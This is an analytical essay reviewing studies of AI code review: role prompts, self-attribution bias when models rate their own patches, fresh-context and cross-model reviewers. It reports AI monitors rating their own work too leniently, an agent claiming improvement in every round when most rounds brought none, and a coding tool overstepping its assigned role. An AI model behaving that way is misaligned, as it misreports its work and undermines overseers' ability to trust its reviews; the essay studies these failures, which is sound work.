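The case for roles is much stronger if a "role" includes everything the developer writes under the job title. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) includes two prompts for finding security flaws. The bare prompt asks the model to review source code for vulnerabilities and report them in a set format. The engineered prompt opens by calling the model "a world-class security researcher", but it also has a scale for rating severity, a table of about 27 types of vulnerability, a list of ways to bypass a login, and advice on false positives. If the engineered prompt finds more flaws, the table is at least as likely to be the cause as the opening description.

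A role prompt can also narrow the search. *MulVul* (2026) describes a system for detecting vulnerabilities in which one model rewrites the instructions in response to another's mistakes. The first prompt called the agent a "security expert" and listed categories of flaw without defining them. The final version used a similar title, "senior security analyst", but it also defined the boundaries between categories, told the agent to compare the code with confirmed patterns, and told it not to speculate about hypothetical flaws. These rules should reduce false alarms, but a reviewer that follows them will also miss any flaw that isn't among the patterns.

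In the leave-page crew, a checklist for the tester could include "try a week with a public holiday". That test would have exposed the planner's mistake if the tester had worked out the expected answer from the calendar instead of the plan. It would work just as well for an agent with no job title. To check whether the title adds anything, a developer can delete it, keep the checklist and rerun the same tasks.

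The other good reason to define roles is to restrict what each agent may do, but a title is a weak way to do this too. Fernández-y-Fernández and Aguilar Cisneros (2026), in *The Role Specialization Model (RSM)*, built a small desktop application with three AI coding tools, each with its own area of work. They assigned the refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) to Qwen Code, but Gemini CLI did it instead, although its job at that point was to analyse the design. The researchers attribute this partly to the lack of an explicit boundary between the two jobs. This single case study had no control, so it can't show how often agents overstep or how much damage they do. But a persona is a poor way to set such a boundary, since Opus might follow it closely and GPT-5.5 might ignore it, whereas withholding a tool works on both.

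## Do language models judge their own code too favourably?

Language models often judge their own code too favourably in the conversation where they wrote it. In a new conversation, the same model shows little bias towards its own patch, though it may still be badly wrong about whether the patch works.

A model shows *self-attribution bias* when it rates work higher because the work appears to be its own. People often confuse this with self-preference, or with simply being unable to see an error.

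The leave-page programmer, whose function stopped one day early, could show all three. With self-preference, it would pick its own function over a correct one from another agent. With self-attribution bias, it would score the function 8 out of 10 straight after writing it but 5 in a new conversation. And it would overlook the missing public holidays in any conversation, because the plan doesn't mention them.

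These problems also have different remedies. A fresh context should remove self-attribution bias, but it can't supply a missing fact. Self-preference matters mainly in pipelines that produce several candidate patches and ask an agent to choose among them.

### Rating the same patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues ran the most direct test on code. They used SWE-bench issues that an older model, LLaMA-70B, had failed to solve, so that many patches would be wrong. Each model got an issue with the relevant files and wrote a patch in one attempt, and the benchmark's tests determined whether the patch was correct. The model then rated the patch's correctness out of 10 in the three settings described earlier: in the same response as the patch (same turn), in answer to a follow-up question (previous turn) and in a new context.

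The paper reports testing ten models but lists eleven, ranging from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, all released in 2024 or 2025.

They used the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separate correct patches from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every correct patch is rated above every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the ratings are no better than chance.

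An invented example with four patches shows what the AUROC picks up and what it misses. The reviewer approves anything rated 7 or more.

| | Ratings of the correct patches | Ratings of the wrong patches | AUROC | Wrong patches approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New context | 9, 8 | 6, 3 | 1.00 | 0 of 2 |
| Every rating one point higher | 10, 9 | 7, 4 | 1.00 | 1 of 2 |
| Only the wrong patches rated higher | 9, 8 | 8, 6 | 0.875 | 1 of 2 |

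If every rating rises by one point, the developer can correct for this by raising the acceptance threshold to 8. But if only the wrong patches gain a point, no threshold separates them from the correct ones, because a threshold of 8 still lets a wrong patch through and a threshold of 9 rejects a correct one.

In the experiment, the AUROC for GPT-5's patches was 0.99 when the model rated them in a new context, 0.92 when the patch was its previous reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. So a wrong patch was rated above a correct one in about 1 of 100 pairs in a new context, but in 8 to 11 of 100 when the model rated a patch in the context where it wrote it. The ratings rose mainly for wrong patches, which is the damaging case, though correct patches may simply have had less room to rise. Every model showed the bias in at least some settings, but these figures are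 for GPT-5 only.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same-turn and previous-turn formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, which suggests that the prompt format alone does not make the model more generous. It fell only when the model had actually written the patch. So a reviewer that passes a test on other models' patches can still do worse on its own.

Telling the model who wrote the code had very little effect on its scores. Khullar and colleagues tested this on patches with security holes, using prompts that said the model had written the patch, said another model had, or didn't mention the author. Each model's average scores were typically within half a point of each other across the three prompts. The scores moved much further when the patch appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation, and in one setting the model became five times as likely to approve an insecure patch.

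There is some reason to doubt the 0.99. A commenter on *self attribution bias when ai monitors go easy on themselves*, the summary that Khullar and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that nearly all the models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. The commenter suggested that the issues might have been easy or that the ratings might not carry much information. Neither possibility undermines the comparison between formats, but a reviewer in a new context may be much less accurate than 0.99 implies.

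The setup is also simpler than a normal session with a coding agent. The model wrote each patch in one attempt, from files already chosen for it, and rated it after a short prompt. A real agent may have spent a hundred turns reading code, running tests and revising its approach. Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study long sessions, or sessions in which the software has summarised earlier turns. The bias could grow as the agent accumulates arguments for its solution, or shrink because the context also records its failed attempts.

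### Errors a model could correct but doesn't

A model that leaves an error in its own answer may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have that knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues a reply of its own that already gives the answer as 3. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the user but finished its own reply without correcting the error.

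Tsui calls the gap the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's own reply ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's correction rate when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that corrects 60% of errors in the user's message and 21% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.21/0.60, or 65%. The errors tested ranged from trivial slips to real mistakes in multi-step maths solutions. Logic puzzles gave a similar average, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

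Training seems to be the cause. The conversations used to train ordinary chat models almost never show a reply that makes a mistake and then corrects it. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that do, its blind spot fell by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models often had the knowledge to correct these errors.

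This finding applies only partly to coding pipelines, for two reasons. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a small or even negative blind spot, and most coding agents now run on such models. Inserted errors also differ from the errors models make on their own. When Tsui showed models maths and factual errors that they had made and left uncorrected, presenting them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They probably could not have caught most of the rest, whether the errors were presented as their own or as someone else's.

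That last result also bears on review in a new session, where the model's own errors become external input. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) gives the blind spot as a reason such reviews should find more errors, but does not measure it directly.

### Choosing its own answer over a better one

Much of the earlier research was about self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) linked the preference to models' ability to recognise their own text. The paper used news summaries, where it is hard to tell whether a model that prefers its own summary is biased or right.

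*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers: maths problems, multiple-choice questions and MBPP+, a set of short Python problems with tests. Eleven open models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that wrote more correct programs were also better at picking the correct program (a correlation of 0.90). When the largest models preferred their own answer and only one of the two was right, it was usually theirs (81% to 89% of the time for programs and multiple-choice questions).

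But the large models still chose their own program in roughly 50% to 75% of the cases where it was wrong and the other was right.

This looks like bias, but a judge that can't solve a problem may fall for any plausible wrong answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. For each problem that the judge had got wrong, they found another model that had also got it wrong, and had the judge compare that model's answer with the same correct one. Then

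self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that the older method measures remained. On news summaries the effect reversed, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than an inferior one from another model.

On the Python problems, something remained for the larger models:

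| Judge | Picks its own wrong program | Excess over another model's wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 1.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7% | 9.0 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 41.0% | 8.4 points |

Roytburg and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues. Qwen2.5-3B chose its own wrong program half the time, but it was just as likely to choose a wrong program it hadn't written. Qwen2.5-72B did favour its own code, though this estimate rests on only 45 problems. All the models are at least a generation behind current ones.

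It isn't clear whether longer reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that models chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and less still with long reasoning. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent, and reasoning sometimes made the Qwen models more biased. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating insecure patches and saw no consistent change. The reasoning models Tsui tested did much better, but they were still working on the answer when they encountered the error. A model rating a finished patch has already committed to it, and that commitment may be harder to undo.

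### Errors the model misses whoever wrote them

Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, asked 11 models to convert short pieces of code from Python 2 to Python 3. Some code runs in both versions but behaves differently. For example, `5/2` gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3, so code that keeps the `/` still runs but returns a different number. On the 20 pieces with traps like this, the models changed the program's behaviour in 262 of 660 attempts.

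Reddy and colleagues then showed each model the old code and its own new code in a separate call, and asked whether the behaviour was the same. The models approved 83 of the 262 faulty conversions (31.7%). Self-attribution bias is an unlikely explanation, since the prompt did not indicate who had written the new code.

Results varied widely around the average. About half the models approved none of their faulty conversions, while one approved all of them. A model could also score 0% by rejecting everything. In one case, the model that approved everything correctly explained that `/` works differently in the two versions of Python, then concluded that the behaviour was the same because the new code used the same operator. It was reviewing in a fresh context, without the author's arguments, so the faulty reasoning was its own.

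Sometimes the code doesn't contain the evidence that a judge needs. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly revise its work and measured the effect on simulated users. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the rounds brought no gain or made things worse. A separate judge read the full work and every change, yet 44% of the rounds it accepted made things worse. The judge made no false acceptances on a task where the work itself showed whether it met the goal. This was a small pilot, but the missing holidays in the leave-page example are the same kind of problem.

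### Newer models

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder work in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks as agents. A second agent running the same model then received the task and the patch in a separate context. It could explore the code but not run it, and it estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

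| Model | Average estimate | Patches actually correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

These reviewers had a fresh context, but they were still far too optimistic and barely better than chance at telling good patches from bad, far below the 0.99 of Khullar and colleagues. The tasks were harder, and the agents had worked on each patch until it looked right to them, which probably left fewer obvious faults. Models may also remember some of the original SWE-bench fixes. Whatever the reason, reviewing code in the context that produced it can't be the main problem on work like this, because even reviewers with a fresh context have so little accuracy to lose.

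Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether judges favoured their own model's patches, using 25 patches per comparison. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, which they interpreted as self-preference. Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%, which they interpreted as the opposite. But both judges rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, and GPT did solve more of the tasks, so the simplest explanation is that its patches were better or at least looked better. The gap was 23 points with GPT as judge and 19 with Gemini, which leaves only about 2 points per judge for self-preference, far too little to detect with so few patches.

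Other tests of recent models change only who is said to have written the work. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 gave a transcript less than 0.2 points more out of 10 when told that Claude had written it. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a larger bias.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that labelling work as a judge's own or another model's changed its score. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked sets of ready-made story elements and then scored one another's sets from 1 to 7. Without labels, the models showed no overall self-preference after the researchers adjusted for set quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.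 With labels, a set scored about 0.4 points higher when described as "your own selection" than when described as the work of "another language model", regardless of which model had picked it.

The effect here is similar in size to the one Khullar and colleagues found, although the two results seem to conflict. A gap of 0.4 is about 7% of a scale from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. Both are small compared with the effect of judging a patch in place. Labels may also matter more for story elements, because there is no right answer to limit how far the scores shift.

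Newer models aren't reliably less biased. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured self-preference in 20 models and found that more capable ones often had no less of it. Differences in how strictly models review can be much larger than any favouritism towards their own work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three coding agents reviewed one another's research papers, and the strictest and most lenient differed by 2.8 points on average. The most lenient, Kimi Code, gave generous scores to all the agents' papers and didn't give its own the highest.

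None of these newer experiments has a model rate its own patch both in the session where it wrote the patch and in a new one. A near-zero result with labels can't replace that comparison, because labels also barely affected the ratings of the older models, which were clearly biased when they rated code in the session where they wrote it.

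## Does a reviewer with a fresh context find more?

A reviewer with a fresh context probably doesn't find many more errors, at least when the errors are planted. The most direct test is *Cross-Context Review*, in which Song Tae-Eun had one model check work both in the session that produced it and in a new session. The model found 28.3% of the planted errors in the original session and 27.1% in the new one. Precision was higher in the new session, where a larger share of the complaints matched a planted error.

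### The Cross-Context Review experiment

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each: a wrong fact, a contradiction, a problem that would show up in real use, a passage that a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. One function counts Korean business days, much like the leave-page function, and one of the errors planted in it makes it count Saturdays as working days.

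Opus 4.6 then reviewed every piece under four conditions, three times each, for 360 reviews in all. A program compared each finding with the planted errors by line number, shared keywords and error type. The current version of the paper gives these results:

| Review | What the reviewer could see | Findings that matched a planted error | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
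| One review in the same session | The work and the conversation behind it | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the original prompt | The work and the user's request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The matching was crude. A finding on exactly the right line counted as a match even if its explanation was wrong. Any report of a bug that nobody had planted counted as a false positive, so some false positives may have been real bugs.

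### How the second version narrowed the claim

In the first version of the paper, Song reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, each with p < 0.01, but those tests used only the first of the three runs. (The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two kinds of review were equally good.) The fresh session scored 37.2% in that run, then 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two, and it ranked first only in the first run. The gap between its best and worst runs is about twice the largest gap between conditions in the table.

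In the second version, Song averaged the runs and corrected for multiple comparisons. Only the advantage over a second same-session review remained statistically significant (p = 0.004). The advantages over the reviewer that also saw the original prompt (p = 0.057) and over a single same-session review (p = 0.26) did not reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

Song also dropped the third run of single same-session reviews. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up that reuses the data, explains that 92% of that run's descriptions of findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. The run had the lowest score of the three, 19.4%, and dropping it raised the average for a single same-session review from 24.6% to 27.1%. With the run included, the comparison with the fresh session has p = 0.021 before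 correction. Much of the original case against self-review therefore rested on doubtful data. The other same-model reviews also lack raw output, and Song describes them as unverified rather than clean.

The surviving result is weaker than it looks because the prompts differed. The specified prompt for the second review told the model that it might have missed something and asked it to focus on parts it hadn't mentioned before. A model that follows this instruction will leave out errors it has already reported. If the program scored only the second list, as the low share of errors found suggests, some of the drop came from the wording. The fresh reviewer was doing a first review. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a second review goes better in a new session, although the second version recommends this.

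### What "same session" meant

Song ran all the reviews through Claude Code's tool for launching subagents, which starts each one with an empty context. To simulate a same-session review, the experiment's script was supposed to put the conversation that produced the work before the review request. But Song did not record the prompts those sessions received, so nobody can check whether the reviewer saw that conversation.

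Even if it did, the simulation differs from ordinary self-review. The specified prompt put the work in the user's message, as Khullar and colleagues did with a patch in their neutral condition. Song's case for fresh sessions also assumes a long history, since a typical working session has more than 50,000 tokens and a review has about 5,000. The model wrote these pieces from fixed prompts, so their histories were probably far shorter, and a fresh session had less to remove.

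The matching program may also have missed some correct findings in the fresh reviews, because these came out mostly in English and the list of planted errors was in Korean. The same-session reviews were in Korean. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), which is mainly about repeated review, reports a score of 37.6% for a single fresh review of the same 30 pieces, with Korean reviews and an improved matching program. Song attributes the rise from 28.6% to the matching and not to better reviews. If so, the choice of matching program moved the score by 9 points, while the fresh session's lead over a single self-review was only 1.5 points.

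Fresh and same-session reviewers also found largely the same errors. Of the errors that either found, both found 59.9% on average, compared with 52.2% for two fresh reviews and 61.8% for two same-session reviews. Moving to a new session changed the list of errors no more than running the same review again.

### Lenient ratings and missed errors

Rating a patch and listing its errors are different tasks, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that models rate their own patches too generously in the conversation where they wrote them. Song's prompt listed five things to check and asked for the location of each problem, and reviewers averaged between four and six findings per piece in every condition. A model can follow such a prompt and still be lenient in its overall verdict, as the evaluator in Anthropic's pipeline was in its early runs.

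The planted errors also came from separate sessions, not from the author's own work. Models are lenient mostly when judging something they have just produced, so the experiment probably understates the harm of reviewing in place.

Tests with planted errors may also overstate how well a fresh reviewer catches the model's own mistakes. A model that has learned that Saturday is part of the weekend can spot code that treats it as a working day. But Tsui's results on natural errors suggest that a model's own mistakes often come from gaps in its knowledge, which a new session doesn't fill.

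A separate reviewer also brought no gain in a test on finished programs. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write solutions to 105 programming-contest problems. It passed 77% with no review, and the same share after critiquing its own code or after a separate call to the same model had reviewed the code against the problem statement. With so few problems, the test could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The prompt also asked the reviewer to judge the code by reading it, and the bugs that survive in contest solutions often show up only when the code is run.

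### Why a fresh context might help

There are at least three reasons why a new session could improve a review:

- **Less anchoring.** The reviewer doesn't see the author's reasoning, so it has no argument to go along with.
- **No authorship cue.** The work appears in the user's message and not in the model's own earlier reply, so the model doesn't treat it as something it has already committed to.
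- **A shorter context.** Models tend to use information less well as their context grows, an effect that researchers call context rot.

Comparing the original session with an empty one can't distinguish these three explanations, because a new session changes all three factors. Two more conditions would separate them. In one, a fresh reviewer also gets the author's full transcript, pasted in as somebody else's. In the other, it gets the same amount of unrelated text. The table shows how each reviewer should do compared with a plain fresh reviewer if only one explanation were true.

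| What the reviewer gets | Anchoring | Authorship cue | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original session | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Fresh session and the author's transcript | Worse | Same | Worse |
| Fresh session and unrelated text | Same | Same | Worse |

None of the experiments here runs all of these conditions, but some provide evidence about individual explanations. Tsui's test comes closest to isolating the authorship cue, which mattered a lot for models without reasoning training and little for reasoning models. Prompt length can't explain why GPT-5 judged its own patches less accurately than Claude Sonnet 4 did in the same layout, because the prompts were roughly the same length.

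The evidence on length is less direct. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests (proposed code changes). The models did better with a 2,000-token prompt containing the changes and a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt that added details such as how the code runs and how its tests are defined. Kumar attributes this to attention being spread too thinly over a long context. But 500 extra tokens is very little for a current model, so the kind of text probably mattered more than the amount.

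### Cognition's review loop

*Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes a loop at Cognition in which a second agent, Devin Review, checks the pull requests written by the company's coding agent, Devin. Cognition reports that Devin Review catches an average of two bugs per pull request, and that about 58% of them are severe, meaning logic errors, missed edge cases or security holes. Yan adds that the loop works best when the two agents share no context beforehand.

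Yan's figure of two bugs per pull request is a vendor's observation about its own product, and it has no control group. Yan gives no figure for a reviewer that shares the author's context, so no published number supports the claim that sharing no context works best. Yan also doesn't report how many findings were false alarms or who confirmed that the bugs were real. The figure is decent evidence that an author agent leaves bugs that a second look can find, but it doesn't show that the second look needs a new session.

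Yan's main explanation is context rot. An author agent may have spent hours reading files, running commands and fixing errors, and the reviewer can skip all of that. This is plausible for sessions that long, but neither Song nor Khullar and colleagues tested them. Yan also suggests that a reviewer without the specification can question the user's instructions, such as a request for an insecure design.

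### What a fresh reviewer doesn't know

A reviewer that sees only the code has to guess what the code is meant to do. The line `while day < end` in the leave-page function is a bug only because both dates count under the plan. Python code normally leaves out the end point, so a reviewer without the plan could reasonably approve the line.

Omissions are even harder to catch, because a patch shows only what changed. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tested models on nine patches in which a coding agent had left out part of the job. Working from the patch alone, the small model Llama-8B accepted all nine, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of the omissions. Even with the full record of the agent's session, Qwen-32B caught only 17%. On a separate set of 15 artificial omissions, adding a line that named the missing piece raised GPT-4.1's catch rate from 53% to 100%. The researchers already knew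 what was missing, so this shows that a reviewer can use a precise requirement, but not that a pipeline can produce one.

Large codebases pose the same problem. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested independent review agents on real bugs that humans had later confirmed. Each agent got a copy of the project and the pull request with its title and description. The best, Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of 1,000 open-source tasks, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6. Results on two private company codebases were up to 25.5% worse. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, against 46.1% in the open-source projects, and the rest required knowledge of the project or a run of the code. (The 24-point gain from one model to the next took about five months. It comes from a different benchmark, but it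 is much larger than any effect of context in Song's data.)

Giving the reviewer more information can reintroduce the author's mistakes. In one task from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model that Yang and colleagues tested approved a faulty condition, because the code comment and the pull request description both stated the intended behaviour. These reviewers had a fresh context in that they had never seen the author's conversation, but they still read the author's claims in the comment and the description.

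So it matters which information the reviewer gets. The user's request describes what the code should do, while in the summary, the author claims that it does. A pipeline can pass on the request and withhold the summary. In Song's experiment, however, adding the request didn't help. Even on the planted omissions, where a request should be most useful, the reviewer with the request found 13% and the reviewer without it found 19%, a difference of about five errors out of 90. The requests were fixed prompts for short, self-contained pieces, so they may have added little to what the work showed. In the follow-up, Song also withheld the request from three reviewer models from other developers, and their F1 scores changed by −0.2, +2.2 and +3.0 points. Song didn't test whether these changes were more than chance.

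*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a review tool that the company GA technologies built for its own developers. Kleene starts three types of reviewer without the coding agent's history. One type reads only the source code, another consults outside sources, and the third reads review rules stored with the project. The reviewers can therefore learn how the team works without reading the coding agent's justification for the change.

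### Who decides which findings count

A reviewer that doesn't know the intent will raise some objections that the user has already settled. In Cognition's loop, the author agent, Devin, compares each finding with the user's instructions and its own earlier decisions, then fixes the bug or dismisses the finding. Yan reports that this step needed its own prompting, and that it keeps the agents from looping, disobeying the user or doing work outside the task.

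Knowing the request helps the author agent judge the reviewer's reports, but it is also the agent most likely to be lenient about its own code. The leave-page programmer, for example, had stated that both dates count, so it could dismiss a correct report about the end date as a misunderstanding. Yan gives no figures on how often Devin dismisses a real bug.

An author agent can also accept too many of its reviewers' suggestions. In one of Qiu and Gill's cases, the task was to add a single option to the table-writing code in Astropy, an astronomy library. An agent without reviewers did it in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. In the version with reviewers, one asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. The main agent changed the code to cover that case, and the patch failed.

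Pipelines can take the decision on each finding away from the author agent. In Kleene's interactive mode, the developer who requested the review records that decision. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes an automatic filter that runs on the same model as the reviewer but sees only the changed lines. It drops a finding only if those lines contradict it, and keeps any finding that depends on other files. The filter is good at removing obviously mistaken findings, but it can't catch a finding that contradicts the user's request because it doesn't know the request either.

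Another option is to require evidence for a dismissal. In an early version of Qiu and Gill's system, a critic agent raised a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic conceded. Qiu and Gill then required the critic to label whether code backed each objection, and the reviewer to cite code before keeping or dropping a disputed finding. On 100 pull requests, the F1 score for matching human reviewers' comments rose from 45.7% to 53.3%. They wrote the rule after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain on new code may be smaller. Under a similar rule, an author agent such as the leave-page programmer couldn't dismiss the report by repeating that both dates count. It would have to cite a line that counts the end date, and the code has no such line.

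## Does it help if the reviewer is a different model?

Changing the reviewer's model helps when the new model is a good reviewer, but can make the code worse when it isn't. Models from different companies miss partly different bugs, but they also share many mistakes, which limits what a second model can add.

### How much a second reviewer can add

Suppose two reviewers each miss a bug with probability *q*, and their misses have correlation *r*. The probability that both miss it is

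*q*² + *r*·*q*(1 − *q*)

The probability that two events both happen is the product of their probabilities plus their covariance, and for two events that each have probability *q*, the covariance is *r*·*q*(1 − *q*). If each reviewer misses 40% of bugs, the formula gives:

| Correlation of misses | Both reviewers miss the bug | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
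| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer is half as useful as an independent one would be.

Reviewers can miss the same bugs without sharing any training data, because some bugs are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all bugs are hard, and every reviewer misses 10% of the easy bugs and 70% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then misses 40% overall, and two reviewers both miss 25%, compared with 16% if their misses were uncorrelated. This is a correlation of about 0.38. A shared misunderstanding, such as a wrong belief about a library, would push it higher.

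According to *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), an approval can multiply the odds that the code is correct by at most one divided by the reviewer's false approval rate, the share of defective work it approves. Approval from a reviewer that passes half of all defective work can therefore at most double the odds, and approval from one that passes 99% can raise them by at most about 1%. If none of the reviewers can detect a bug, a second or third approval adds no evidence that the code is free of it.

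### Two models reviewing each other's code

The clearest sign that a different model helps comes from Greptile, a company that sells AI code review. In *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, Caridad (2026) collected 500 pull requests by Claude Code and 500 by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and listed verified bugs in them. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed every pull request three times. The two models found 60.0% and 62.0% of the high-severity bugs in each other's code, but 53.7% and 50.5% in their own.

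GPT-5.5 did better than Opus when reviewing Claude's code and worse when reviewing Codex's. Both models reviewed both sets, so the gap can't come from one model being the better reviewer or one set being harder.

Caridad suggests that each model overlooks the kinds of bug it tends to write. For example, missing behaviour made up 35.1% of the bugs in Claude's pull requests and 24.2% in Codex's, and GPT-5.5 was better than Opus at finding it. But the mix of bugs explains very little of the gap between a model's success on its own code and on the other's. Weighting each model's success on the eight kinds of bug by how common they were in each set predicts a gap of less than one point. The actual gap was about nine points, so most of it arises within each kind of bug.

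Greptile has a commercial interest in the result, since it now offers a feature that sends each pull request to a model that didn't write it. Caridad gives no false alarm rates. GPT-5.5 found very few of the bugs until Caridad told it to aim for seven to ten comments per review, so the exact percentages depend on the prompt.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same two models in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* to test whether review improves the code, which matters more in a pipeline. One model drafted solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each problem and its draft and returned a final program without running any code.

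| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

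GPT-5.5's drafts improved by 18 points when Claude reviewed them and by 13 when GPT-5.5 reviewed them itself. Even the best mixed pair did slightly worse than Claude working alone. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's drafts than Claude did and broke four times as many. Only ten of Claude's drafts were failing, and GPT-5.5 broke more than ten, so it would have done net harm even if it had fixed every failing one.

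The prompt may have contributed to this damage, because the reviewer always had to return a complete program. Xiang and colleagues read some of the cases and found that GPT-5.5 tended to replace a working solution with a new design, whereas Claude tended to repair one detail, but they didn't count how often each happened. One of the fixes they inspected only removed stray formatting that had stopped the test software from reading the program, so part of GPT-5.5's improvement may not have come from finding bugs.

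This doesn't contradict Greptile's result, because Greptile measured only the bugs found. A reviewer can find more of the real bugs in another model's code and still do harm by changing code that was correct.

### Is it the difference or the ability?

Song's follow-up experiment, which used the same 150 planted errors as the comparison of fresh and same-session reviews, offers a way to estimate the correlation. A fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the work, found 56 of the errors. GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same errors, and both missed 65. Independent reviewers with the same success rates would both have missed about 54, so their misses had a correlation of about 0.3. (When the miss rates differ, the formula becomes *q*₁*q*₂ + *r*√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂)).)

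Together the two models found 85 errors, or 56.7%, while two fresh Opus reviews found 64, or 42.7%. But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64, as many as the two Opus reviews together. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces where every review had succeeded. The mixed pair found 56.6% of the errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 52.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gain over two Opus reviews may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

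Weaker reviewers didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, had an F1 score of at most 27.0%, against 28.6% for Opus in a fresh session. The results also depended on the kind of work. Opus scored higher than GPT-5.4 on the Python code (40.7% to 37.2%), even though Opus had written it, but GPT-5.4 scored higher on the tutorials (42.1% to 24.5%). There were only ten pieces of each kind, and Song didn't test these differences for significance.

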